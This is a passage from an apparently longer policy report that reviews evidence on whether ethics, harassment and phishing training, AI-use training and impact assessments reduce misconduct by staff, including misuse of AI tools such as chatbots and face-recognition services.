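Michael Mumford and Shane Connelly, psychologists at the University of Oklahoma, worked on all four reviews, so the disagreement did not come from rival camps. The later reviews also include the studies in the earlier ones, which makes the four closer to two running estimates than to four independent ones. The estimate for the sciences rose as newer courses were added. Courses may have improved, as Watts and colleagues think, or researchers may have become better at designing tests that match what a course teaches.

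The word "behavior" in the table can mislead because Waples and colleagues counted a study as measuring ethical behavior if trainees chose the ethical action from a set of options on a test. Someone who ticks "I would report the error to the client" scores well even if they didn't report the last error. One of the most common measures they found, the Defining Issues Test, asks people to rank the considerations that matter in a series of moral dilemmas. Medeiros and colleagues combined behavior with decision-making and moral reasoning to get the figure of 0.46. Nearly all the evidence in these meta-analyses is therefore at the second level, and it does not prove that training reduces misconduct.

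Some of the variation between studies comes from how researchers ran them. Antes and colleagues, as cited by Gulseren and Turner, found an average d of 0.61 when the instructor also wrote the evaluation and 0.29 when someone else did. Instructors who evaluate their own courses may be better teachers, or they may choose a test that suits the course. Watts and colleagues found 0.52 for voluntary courses and 0.26 for compulsory ones, a gap that is probably partly a selection effect. Employers' courses are usually compulsory, so the lower figure is the better guide for them. The lack of a comparison group does not seem to explain the good results, since Watts and colleagues found 0.52 in studies that only tested people before and after training and 0.47 in studies that also tested an untrained group.

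Few studies follow people out of the classroom, but some of those that do find that teaching changes behavior. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* describes two randomized trials, an original and a replication, in which Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues gave students classes on the ethics of eating animals. The students then ate less meat at a local restaurant. Teaching can evidently change an everyday choice, but students give up little by ordering a vegetable dish, whereas a salesperson who refuses to pay a bribe may lose the contract.

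### Which formats do better

The averages combine formats whose effects differed widely. In the business figures from Medeiros and colleagues, training for working professionals had a d of 1.10 on decisions and reasoning, compared with 0.35 for university courses. The effect was 0.80 for courses of four to nine hours, 0.32 for courses of 45 hours or more, and 0.22 for courses of one to three hours, though the last estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. Highly interactive courses had an effect of 0.63, compared with 0.35 for the least interactive. In nearly every format, training changed attitudes less than it changed decisions and reasoning.

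These comparisons come from different courses with different students, and course lengths were not randomly assigned. Half-day and one-day workshops are a common format for professionals, so the studies of courses that long may be the same ones that studied professionals. An employer that extends a one-hour module to five hours can't count on quadrupling its effect.

The effect of a course also depends on its purpose. Waples and colleagues sorted programs by purpose, and Gulseren and Turner give the results as a d of 0.12 for compliance courses, 0.29 for general education and 1.66 for courses meant to develop participants professionally. The last figure is doubtful because it would put the average trainee above 95% of untrained people, which is more likely to happen when a test closely follows the course than when a course greatly changes trainees' ethics. The small effect for compliance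 courses is more plausible, and those courses are the most similar to a company's training on its AI rules. Employees in the ECI survey described their training as mostly about regulations and standards, although practitioners said they were aiming for something else.

A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle Todd and colleagues, included in Gulseren and Turner's review, found that online ethics courses worked best for teaching codes of conduct and guidelines, while face-to-face courses worked best for teaching people to notice ethical problems and think them through. An online module is therefore a reasonable way to tell staff what the AI rules are, but a weaker way to teach them to recognize that a file without names can still identify a client.

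### A licensing exam that changed

The best evidence on conduct comes from a natural experiment in American finance involving the Series 66, a qualifying exam for people who give investment advice and sell securities. According to MIT Sloan, an association of state securities regulators (NASAA) designs the exam, and FINRA, the securities industry's own regulator, runs it. Until the end of 2009, about 80% of the exam covered rules and ethics, such as the duty to put a client's interests first, and 20% covered technical material. On January 1, 2010, the split became 50–50. NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011) includes financial ratios and the internal rate of return, a measure of an investment's yield, among the technical topics.

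Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers who held the same credential but had passed different versions of its exam. The older version covered more rules and ethics. Among advisers who worked for the same employer in the same location in the same year, those who had passed the older version were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct.

This design deals well with the problem of undetected misconduct, because colleagues in the same office in the same year have much the same supervisors, clients and regulators. If the detection rate is the same for both groups, it cancels out when researchers divide one group's recorded misconduct by the other's.

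The researchers then asked whether the older exam had only taught people more rules. Advisers might break an obscure disclosure requirement out of ignorance, but they already know that stealing from clients is forbidden. Walsh, in *Can ethics be taught?*, an article for MIT's business school, reports that the gap between the two groups also appeared, and persisted, in cases of fraud and theft. Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that the exam affected advisers' view of acceptable conduct as well as their knowledge. The exam seems to have made advisers more willing to follow the rules, which is the third link in the chain from a rule to an avoided violation and the hardest for training to influence.

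Advisers' later career moves fit this interpretation. Wells Fargo advisers who had passed the older exam were more likely to leave after the bank's fraudulent accounts scandal became public. Across the industry, those who had passed the older exam were also 6.5% more likely to leave a firm before it had a major scandal, according to Walsh.

The least experienced advisers responded most to the exam. Advisers with a record of misconduct, and those at firms where misconduct was common, often showed no effect.

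This result calls for some caution. In any given year, advisers who passed before 2010 had held the qualification longer than those who passed afterwards, and had entered the business in a different climate. The researchers compared advisers with similar experience, which reduces this problem but doesn't quite remove it. The exam may also have changed in other ways. RIA Compliance Consultants' *Recent Changes Regarding the Series 65 and Series 66 Examinations* (2010) records that the pass mark for a sister exam, the Series 65, rose from 68.5% to 72% on the same day. If the Series 66 also became harder to pass, a somewhat different set of people would have qualified. However, Kowaleski and colleagues find that differences in who qualified do not by themselves explain the result.

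A fall of one-fourth is compatible with the tiny effects in the meta-analyses, because a small average shift can matter a good deal when only the employees most inclined to break a rule do so. Suppose these inclinations follow a bell curve and only the top 5% of employees act on them. A course that lowered everyone's inclination by a d of just 0.14 would cut the offenders from 5% to about 3.75%, which is one-fourth fewer. But the course would have to affect the most inclined employees as much as everyone else, and the exam often failed to change the behavior of advisers with a record of misconduct.

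### Whether the result carries over to an online module

Ordinary workplace training lacks several features of the exam. Candidates must pass it to do the job, so they have to study, and they can fail. They tend to take it early, before they have picked up habits from colleagues. American investors can look up an adviser's disciplinary history in public databases, so a record of misconduct stays with advisers who change employers. Andrew Sutherland, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that ethics training can work by making people value their reputation more and feel worse about misconduct. The first effect is unlikely where nobody can check a person's reputation.

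A typical module on AI rules takes an hour or less, and staff of all ages take it because the system keeps sending reminders. If an employee later pastes a client's accounts into a chatbot, any record of it stays in a personnel file. The exam result is therefore weak support for such a module. It is better support for something closer to a license, with a test that people can fail, given to new staff before they get access to the tool. Sullivan & Cromwell's rule that lawyers must finish two modules before using generative AI is partly like this, though finishing a module is not the same as passing a demanding exam.

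The study also compares more ethics content with less. Everyone in it had passed an exam that was at least half rules and ethics, so it can't show what a course does for people who have had no ethics training. The first hour of instruction might prevent more misuse than the fiftieth, particularly careless misuse. A doctor who has never heard that a chatbot's maker may store what users type could change their behavior after being told once. The Evansville police officer, who already knew the rule, is more like the advisers whom the exam did not affect.

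Training had the least effect in firms where misconduct was already common. This matters most after a scandal, because organizations usually promise training in response to exposed misconduct. One exposed case doesn't prove that misconduct is common across a workplace. But if an investigation finds that many staff broke the rules and managers tolerated it, the regulator has reason to expect less from training there than the average result suggests.

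### Harassment training and the risk of backlash

Sexual harassment training has a longer record in ordinary workplaces, and some of the results are discouraging. In surveys of US federal workers, 42% of women in 1980 reported experiencing at least one of six forms of harassment in the previous two years. By 1987, three-quarters of federal workers had completed training, but the figure was still 42%, and in 1994 it was 44%. Training can make people more willing to call something harassment, which would hide a real improvement, but the surveys asked about particular acts, which limits that effect.

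Women who are harassed often leave their jobs, so a program that prevents harassment should, over time, leave more women in management. In *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, Dobbin and Kalev (2019) used this outcome because it does not depend on anyone reporting harassment. They surveyed 805 private employers about when they introduced their programs and matched the answers to the federal government's annual counts of staff by sex, race and type of job from 1971 to 2002. They then compared each workplace before and after it adopted a program, adjusting for its other personnel policies and for trends in its state and industry.

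The results depended on whom the employer trained. After employers introduced training for managers, the shares of white, black and Asian-American women in management rose. In workplaces with the fewest women managers, the share of white women rose by an estimated 16%, a relative increase that would raise a 5% share to about 5.8%. In workplaces where women already held more than 37.5% of management jobs, the shares of black, Hispanic and Asian-American women each rose by 14 to 16%.

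Training for all employees had no such benefit. The share of white women in management fell afterward, mainly in workplaces that already had the most women managers.

Dobbin and Kalev attribute the difference to how the two kinds of course treat participants. Manager courses teach people to look for signs of trouble and step in, which treats them as allies of the victim. Employee courses typically cover the law, the forbidden acts and the punishments, which treats the men taking them as suspects. Laboratory studies they cite found that employee courses improve knowledge of harassment and of the employer's policy. But men who had already scored high on a scale of likelihood to harass often scored higher after the course, an effect that a knowledge test alone would miss.

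A similar pattern holds for bystander training, which teaches people to intervene when they see a problem. US Army trainees who took such a course were more likely to report, four months later, that they had stepped in to stop sexual assault or stalking. People may exaggerate their good deeds, but these reports are at least about behavior.

The evidence on employers is indirect because the share of women in management depends on hiring, promotion and pay as well as on harassment. Employers also chose when to adopt each program, perhaps after a lawsuit or a change of leadership. An employer that trains its managers may also be signaling that it wants more women promoted. Dobbin and Kalev tested that explanation using diversity training for managers, which should send the same signal, and found that it did not have the same effect. The data also end before online courses became common, so they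 provide little evidence about modules that employees take alone.

The backlash probably doesn't transfer to AI, since it seems to come from men who felt accused or threatened, and a rule about chatbots has no obvious equivalent. A course that consists of forbidden uses and penalties could still teach staff to hide what they do, as university students in the study by Mehreen and colleagues suggested a threatening rule would. The result for managers is more useful to an organization deploying AI. A manager who knows what misuse looks like can ask where a citation came from, or why an officer runs so many face searches and closes so few cases, even if the person who broke the rule learned nothing from the training.

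## Training staff in security and in the use of AI

Employers can rarely watch harassment or fraud as it happens, but they can send their staff a fake phishing email and see who falls for it. A phishing email pretends to come from a trustworthy sender, such as the payroll office, to get the reader to click a harmful link or type in a password. The employer detects close to 100% of clicks, at the same rate for trained and untrained staff, so researchers can compare the two groups' conduct directly.

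Clicking a phishing link also resembles careless AI misuse, such as pasting a client's letter into a public chatbot or sending off a chatbot's answer without opening the sources it cites. In both cases an employee makes a decision in a few seconds during ordinary work, and usually nothing bad happens. But while nobody gains anything by clicking a phishing link, a chatbot saves its user time, so staff who know an AI rule still have a reason to break it.

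### The UC San Diego Health experiment

Between January and October 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system in California, ran eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analyzed the clicks of more than 19,500 employees, including doctors, nurses, IT staff and administrators. The hospital used ten different emails, including one about a change to the vacation policy and another about a traffic violation.

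The hospital randomly assigned its staff to five groups of about 3,950 and kept each person in the same group throughout. In one group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message. In the other four, clicking opened a training page. The page was either static text or an interactive series of questions, and its advice was either general or about the email the person had just fallen for. Researchers call this embedded training because staff are taught during ordinary work, at the moment they make a mistake.

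On average, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the four training groups than in the untrained group. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it varied a great deal from email to email. When the email warned of a problem with the person's account, 3.4% of untrained staff clicked, compared with about 1.1% of trained staff. When it concerned the vacation policy, 31.0% of untrained staff and 30.8% of trained staff clicked. No version of the training page was consistently the best.

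UC San Diego's news article *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* rounds the result and reports that training reduced the likelihood of clicking "by 2%". The researchers found a drop of about 2 percentage points, for example from 10% to 8%, but a reader could take "by 2%" to mean a fall from 10% to 9.8%.

The choice of email had a far larger effect than the training. Across all groups, the least successful email got 1.8% of recipients to click, and the most successful got 30.8%. An employer that sent hard emails in spring and easy ones in autumn could therefore report a large improvement even if its staff had learned nothing. Ruling this out requires a comparison group that receives the same emails but no training.

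UC San Diego Health also requires every employee to take an online security course each year, with a heavy emphasis on phishing. Staff join at different times, so in any month some had finished the course within the past 30 days and others almost a year earlier. In previous studies, scores on security quizzes returned to their pre-training level four to five months after training. If the annual course worked and its effect faded like that, staff who had just taken it should have clicked on fewer phishing links. Ho and colleagues found no measurable difference, even between those staff and people who were overdue after more than a year. The study had no group that had never faced the requirement, so it can't exclude a benefit that lasts for years without fading, but the quiz results make that unlikely.

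### Why the training pages did so little

The hospital showed a training page only to staff who clicked on a test email. About 10% did in a typical monthly round, so the rest got no lesson. Passing a test was weak evidence that someone didn't need the training, because 56% of staff clicked at least once during the eight months, and hundreds of people who had avoided seven emails fell for the eighth.

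Only staff who had clicked before saw the pages, so unless they warned their colleagues, the whole benefit must have come through them. At a typical point in the experiment, perhaps three in ten staff had clicked before. A drop of 1.7 points across a whole group would then mean a drop of between five and six points among those three in ten. This rough estimate suggests that the pages had a respectable effect on the minority who saw them.

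Many of those employees didn't read the training material. Depending on the version, 37% to 51% of training sessions lasted zero seconds, meaning the employee closed the page at once. Over half of all sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed fewer than a quarter. Tiredness with repeated training doesn't seem to be the reason, since people completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones. In laboratory studies, by contrast, volunteers have spent up to 15 minutes on the material, which may be why those studies report much larger benefits.

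One result looks more promising. Among staff who received an interactive page, those who had finished a session were about 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who had not. Some or all of this difference may be a selection effect, because the hospital randomly assigned the pages but staff chose whether to finish them. People who answer every question on a page they could close are probably more careful, or less busy, than colleagues who close it, and would click on fewer phishing links even without training. The result therefore doesn't show that requiring everyone to finish would help.

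Ho and colleagues offer some evidence that finishing the training does more than identify careful people. If it didn't, employees who finished the static page should also have done better, and they did not. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because finishing the interactive page is a better sign of diligence. It required answering all the questions, while finishing the static page only required reaching the bottom and pressing a button. Ho and colleagues leave the matter open. An employer could settle it by requiring a random half of its staff to finish the training.

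Making training compulsory can raise completion, as it did for the two AI modules that Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers had to take, but it can't make people pay attention. The annual course at UC San Diego Health was also compulsory, and on average 84% of staff were up to date with it.

### What a two-point reduction is worth

Suppose an organization sends a phishing email to 10,000 staff and 10% of them click. If training cuts that rate to 8%, the number of clicks falls from 1,000 to 800. Training has then reduced clicks by a fifth, while changing what 2 in every 100 staff did.

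The value of the 200 avoided clicks depends on how the harm arises. An attacker who wants to get into a network may need only one password, and 800 chances are nearly as good as 1,000. This is why Ho and colleagues recommend spending money on technical measures instead, such as password managers that won't fill in a password on a fake site. With many kinds of AI misuse, each act does separate harm. If staff paste 1,000 patients' records into a public chatbot, each record exposes a different person, so pasting 200 fewer protects 200 patients, though it doesn't help the other 800.

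To get that two-point improvement, the hospital tested its staff every month for eight months and corrected them within seconds of each mistake. After an AI scandal, organizations more often promise a yearly module, which is closer to the annual course that made no measurable difference.

### Harm from training, and the effect of a reminder

Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, found a larger effect in the wrong direction. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022) worked with a company that sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Only a randomly chosen half of the employees were shown a training page if they took a dangerous step, such as typing in their password. Reading the page was voluntary, as it usually is in practice.

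The trained half of the staff clicked 3,593 times and the untrained half 3,087 times. The trained half also took the dangerous step about 27% more often (2,730 times against 2,155). The difference came from people who failed repeatedly. Staff were assigned to the two halves at random, so the kind of people in each half probably doesn't explain it.

A questionnaire suggests a possible reason. Among the employees who remembered the training page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have mistaken the page for a security system that had just stopped a real attack, and concluded that clicking was fairly safe. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it, so this evidence is only suggestive. Nirschl and colleagues had a similar worry that AI policies may reassure people who would otherwise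 have been cautious.

The company also tested warning banners on the simulated emails, with staff in three equally large groups. Those who saw no banner clicked 3,964 times. Those who saw a short banner saying that the message looked suspicious clicked 1,427 times, and those whose banner also listed the reasons for suspicion clicked 1,289 times. The banners therefore cut clicks by about two-thirds, and the extra explanation made no reliable difference. This may overstate the banners' effect, because the company put them only on its own test emails and staff could have learned that a banner meant a test.

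Two years later, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to find out which part of embedded training is effective. Failing a test teaches people something, but it also reminds them that phishing exists and makes them wonder who knows about their mistake. In 2021, 4,554 employees of a Swiss company each received three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Some of those who failed saw a training page. Others saw no page but received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A comparison group received neither.

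For each group, the table shows how many of the employees who failed at least one test repeated the mistake.

| Response to a failed test | Clicked in two tests | Clicked in all three | Gave login details in two tests | Gave login details in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 15.0% | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 33.1% | 12.6% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email, manager in copy | 26.5% | 6.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |

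Training made people less likely to keep giving away their login details but did not reliably reduce clicks. The warning email reduced both, although it contained no advice on how to recognize phishing. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works as a periodic reminder and that its content adds little. Interviews with 25 employees support this conclusion, since even those with the most failures said the training page contained nothing new or useful. But the email also told people that their manager knew they had failed. Its effect could be due to fear of embarrassment just as easily as to the reminder, and this experiment can't separate the two.

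Training people the next day, when they might have more time, was as effective as training them on the spot. Offering a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email did not improve behavior, and compulsory training for people who had failed twice produced no significant gain.

The two Zurich experiments may have produced different results on training because one lasted six weeks and the other 15 months. Earlier research found that the effect of a phishing exercise lasts roughly 10 to 30 days. A reminder could easily last through the shorter study but wear off long before the end of the longer one, which also gave a false sense of safety more time to do damage.

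Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, examined whether phishing training can make people more likely to click, using records of 17 simulated phishing campaigns that covered 19,341 faculty and staff at a large research university between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one simulated email, and so had seen a training page, clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not clicked. Most of this gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for that, they estimate that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance of clicking on the next email by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the estimate can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of clicking and having nothing bad happen.

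The design of the page seemed to matter. Pages that explained how phishing exploits emotions, or that urged people to report suspicious messages, largely removed the increase, while pages that marked up the warning signs in the email made it slightly larger. But each campaign had its own email and its own page, so this comparison rests on 17 cases.

### Studies that found a benefit

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky et al., 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees in 20 companies of one European group throughout 2024. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before resuming work. The share of emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months.

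There was no untrained group, and the emails varied at least as much as those in San Diego. One fooled 36% of its recipients and two fooled nobody. Tóth and colleagues also stress that about 70% of those who failed once never failed again, which they credit to the immediate feedback. But only 5.1% of all the emails led to an unsafe action. Someone who failed once and then received five more emails, each with that average risk, would have a 77% chance of never failing again even without learning anything, so the 70% figure is not evidence of learning. New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce at hiring times but accounted for about a quarter of the failures, which is a reason to train people when they arrive.

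An encouraging early result on phishing training at an American financial technology company disappeared in the full trial. *Does Phishing Training Work?*, a poster by Rozema and Davis (2025) covering roughly 4,000 employees, reported that "training has an impact" and that interactive training raised the reporting of phishing emails by 37% compared with no training. Their full paper, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025), covers 12,511 employees. The company randomly assigned them to a video course, a video course with interactive exercises, or no training until after the study, and then sent each person one simulated phishing email. Staff with the interactive exercises reported 9.9% of the emails and untrained staff 8.9%, a difference well within chance. The staff with interactive exercises also clicked very slightly more often, at 10.4% compared with 9.8%.

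The full paper is better evidence than the poster, but it does not prove that training has no effect. For legal reasons, the company needed nearly everyone to finish a course, so the untrained group had only 462 people. With a group that small, the true effect of training could be anything from a decrease of about two percentage points in the click rate to an increase of three and a half. A benefit as large as the one at UC San Diego Health is just within that range. Training also seemed to help people with the most convincing emails and make them do worse on the easy ones, but another trial would have to confirm this.

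Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) pooled 69 studies of security training for ordinary computer users. The average effect on knowledge and attitudes was very large (d = 1.02). The effect on behavior was 0.36, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to 0.80. Julia Prümmer told Cybersecurity Dive that the field has become "extremely good at changing these precursors to behaviour" but not the behavior itself. Ethics courses show much the same pattern, improving knowledge and attitudes more than behavior.

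### Whether instruction makes people check AI output

Staff may have more to learn from AI training than from phishing training. Most office workers have heard of phishing, and Lain and colleagues think that people fall for it through inattention more than ignorance. Ignorance about chatbots is much more common, as Nirschl and colleagues found when they asked ChatGPT users how it handles their data. An hour of training could correct that. Getting people to check an answer that looks finished is more like the phishing problem, because they usually know that chatbots make mistakes but have to remember it at the right moment.

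*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports an early experiment on this, run in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. The researchers gave them realistic tasks and randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a brief introduction to writing good prompts. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results.

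About half of the consultants instead received a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. The spreadsheet pointed to one answer, but details in the interview notes pointed to another. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI answered correctly, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 without the introduction and 60% of those who used it with the introduction.

The gap between the two AI groups is less certain than the harm from using AI. With roughly 125 people in each group, chance would produce a ten-point gap about one time in ten. If the gap is real, a plausible explanation is that instruction in prompting teaches people to get more out of a model and makes them more confident in the result. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023 and might not be misled by this case. The experiment is still useful because Dell'Acqua and colleagues judged people by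 the work they handed in, whereas many studies of AI training ask people how much they have learned.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of people using AI to get something done, including the one at Boston Consulting Group. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it against another source, and relying on it in a decision. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. When people relied less on wrong answers, researchers have mostly inferred that they checked more.

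General warnings did little to reduce the influence of AI output. Kıyak and colleagues showed medical students the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and the students followed its diagnostic advice as much as students who saw no notice. Spearing and colleagues made people more skeptical of AI in general, but specific false claims written by AI influenced them as much as before. Both experiments recorded what people did or believed after seeing AI output, so they are better evidence than a quiz about AI.

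More specific help worked better. When Cabrera and colleagues told people where a system tended to fail, people found more of its errors in three kinds of task. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the system listed its sources. Adding an explanation made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make checking easier, while an explanation may only make an answer feel complete.

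An AI course for lawyers would therefore do better to spend less time on the fact that chatbots make mistakes and more on the mistakes lawyers are likely to encounter, such as an invented quotation attributed to a real case. The evidence for this is still limited, and people in a short experiment may pay more attention to a description of the system's weaknesses than employees would months after a course.

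AI literacy, which the EU's AI Act wrote into law in 2024, covers the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. According to *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), researchers usually evaluate tools for teaching it only by asking users to rate their own literacy. To go beyond self-ratings, Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 313 adults recruited online to watch a video on the history of AI or to play the part of a language model in training, guessing the next word and learning which answers people prefer. Each person then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no particular reason, or steered them toward a certain hotel. The results cover the 274 people who passed the attention checks and stayed within the limits on interaction.

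People who had done the role-play rated their own AI literacy at 55 out of 70, on average, against 51 for those who had watched the video. Their odds of giving in to the chatbot were also 42% lower, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 4% to 65%. The self-ratings measure what people think they know, while the decisions to pay or to book measure conduct. Those decisions tested only resistance to persuasion, and nobody had to check a fact. The trained group also gave to the charity less often, so the tutorial may have made people warier of all requests, not only bad ones. The experiment took place in one sitting, so it did not test whether the effects lasted.

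An employer could test whether staff check a chatbot's work in much the same way as it tests them for phishing. It could plant a false reference in a random sample of the drafts that its approved chatbot produces, record who removes it, and intercept the drafts in which nobody does. If it randomly chose who took an AI course first, comparing them with staff who had not yet taken it would show whether the course made people check. As with phishing tests, the employer would need to account for difficulty, because an absurd reference is easier to spot than a plausible one.

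### Training that federal agents did not take

Some organizations let staff use AI without requiring any training. *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined seven law enforcement agencies that used outside face-recognition services, including Clearview AI. It found that all seven had begun using the services without requiring training in the technology. The agencies that kept records had run about 60,000 searches, nearly all of their total, before requiring training. By April 2023, only two of the seven required it.

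FBI officials told colleagues that certain staff had to take a course before using one of the services. In practice the bureau only recommended the course, and ten of the 196 staff who had used the service had completed it. Anyone who relied on the officials' description, including the bureau's own privacy staff, would have overestimated how many users were trained. An outside regulator could make the same mistake with any organization that describes its training but does not supply completion records.

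GAO checked whether agents had taken the training, but did not compare the accuracy or legality of searches by trained and untrained agents. With only ten trained users, such a comparison would have been of little use. GAO's figures therefore don't measure how many of the 60,000 searches were improper.

GAO made ten recommendations on training and on protecting privacy and civil rights. The Department of Homeland Security issued a directive on face recognition in September 2023, and the Justice Department issued an interim policy that December. In November 2026, reviews of police in New York and the UK showed similar gaps outside the federal government. A short course could teach officers that a face match is only a lead, provided someone checks that they have taken the course before they run a search.

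## Impact assessments

An impact assessment is the natural place for a police force to decide that officers must finish a course before they run a face search. The officers will probably never read the assessment, so it can reduce misuse only through changes like this.

### The steps, applied to a face-search service

Templates divide the work differently. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which the civil-society group wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, has five phases. Most templates cover much the same six tasks, though. Suppose that a police force wants to buy a service like Clearview AI and writes its assessment before signing the contract. The writers would:

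1. describe the system, including who will run searches, for what purpose and how often;
2. name the people it affects, who include everyone whose photo the vendor holds as well as suspects;
3. rate the risks, such as a false match that leads to an arrest, or an officer who looks up a neighbor;
4. choose safeguards against the worst of them;
5. decide whether to go ahead, go ahead on narrower terms or drop the plan;
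6. review the assessment on a fixed date, or sooner if the use of the system changes.

Writers of an impact assessment can most easily overlook staff misuse when they rate the risks. Many templates score a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The writers might give wrongful arrest a 3 for likelihood and a 5 for severity, a score of 15. They would probably score personal searches by looking for past cases in the force's disciplinary records. If they find none, they might choose 1 for likelihood and 4 for severity. A score of 4 puts the risk near the bottom of the list, where it is unlikely to get a safeguard. But Evansville's records would also have shown no cases until the department counted its licenses. Writers who assumed that most personal searches go unnoticed might choose 3 for likelihood, which triples the score to 12.

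Canada's federal government leaves less to the judgment of those who write the assessments. A department that wants to automate an administrative decision must answer a standard questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score places the system at one of four levels, and higher levels require stricter safeguards. The department still supplies the answers, so the assessment misses any risk the department overlooks.

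### Which misuse an assessment can prevent

An assessment has its largest effect when it leads the organization to drop the system. If a police force never buys the service, its officers have no accounts to abuse, although some might still ask colleagues elsewhere to run searches for them, as officers did after their departments banned Clearview. Limiting who has access also helps. If the force gives accounts to ten trained analysts instead of all 200 detectives, 190 fewer people have accounts to misuse, regardless of their attitude to the rules.

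The third useful outcome is a record of who searched for what, but its value depends on how supervisors check it. The Evansville officer typed in a real case number, so an assessment that recommended only a case-number field would have made no difference. If it had also recommended that a supervisor compare the photos from a random sample of searches with the case files each month, there would have been a fair chance of exposing the officer.

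An impact assessment can't prevent misuse of a tool its writers don't know about. The Australian medical staff who pasted patient data into a public chatbot were using a tool outside their hospitals' approved systems, so even a careful assessment of an approved system would not have mentioned it. Organizations often lack a complete list of the AI their staff use. New York State auditors criticized New York City in August 2026 for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of tools. The increase may reflect better reporting or only more use of AI, and neither would make the list complete.

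An assessment also does little if the organization has already made its decision. Once a police force has signed a three-year contract and announced it, the writers can't recommend dropping the service without embarrassing someone senior. They can still add logging or training, but they have a strong incentive to score the risks in a way that justifies the purchase. Readers can't easily tell whether this happened unless the assessment is dated before the contract and records at least one change the organization made because of it.

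People who write impact assessments also depend on what colleagues tell them. For example, an assessment that relied on FBI officials' description of their face-recognition training would have listed it as a working safeguard when hardly any users had taken the course.

The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) concluded that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. The agency interviewed people who build, sell and use AI in education, employment, migration, policing and public benefits (Riehle, 2026, *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*). Interviews can show that this confusion exists, but they can't measure how common it is.

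### What happened when governments made firms plan

For decades, governments have required firms to assess their own risks, and researchers have measured some of the results. Coglianese and Nash (2006) call such rules management-based. One of their examples is Responsible Care, a program run by the chemical industry's trade association. It requires plant managers to assess possible accidents, write an emergency plan and train employees, but does not prescribe any technology or level of safety. AI impact assessments likewise let deployers choose their own safeguards.

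Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied laws on toxic chemicals in 14 US states. The laws required each plant to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear used a natural experiment, comparing changes in pollution between states that adopted such laws and states that did not. Plants under the laws reduced their toxic releases more than plants elsewhere.

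A second study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, examined the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 and state pollution-prevention programs, using differences in when states adopted their programs and how they designed them. It reported strong evidence that such programs can affect pollution.

Both studies compare changes over time, so a state that had always been cleaner would not distort the results, but one that tightened its other environmental rules in the same years could. The detection problem also arises here, because plants report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

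These results may also apply less well to AI, because planning probably helps more when managers have overlooked a problem than when they profit from it. A plant that wastes chemicals loses money, so a mandatory review can uncover savings that managers are glad to make. But a firm that reviews how its staff use chatbots may find that the forbidden uses save the most time.

California's rule on workplace injuries is closer to the measures organizations promise after an AI scandal. Since July 1991, the state has required every employer to run a written injury and illness prevention program. The employer must put someone in charge, look for hazards, correct them, investigate injuries and train staff. In *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2011) examined the rule for RAND, a research organization, in manufacturing, transport,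 utilities, wholesale trade and health care.

The researchers first compared California's rate of workplace deaths with other states' rates and found no sign that California improved more after the rule took effect. They then looked at workplaces that inspectors had visited, and asked whether employers that broke the rule had worse injury records beforehand and whether injuries fell after an inspector cited them for it.

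The answers depended on which part of the rule the employer had broken. The table gives the results from data that OSHA, the federal safety agency, collected mostly from workplaces with at least 40 employees.

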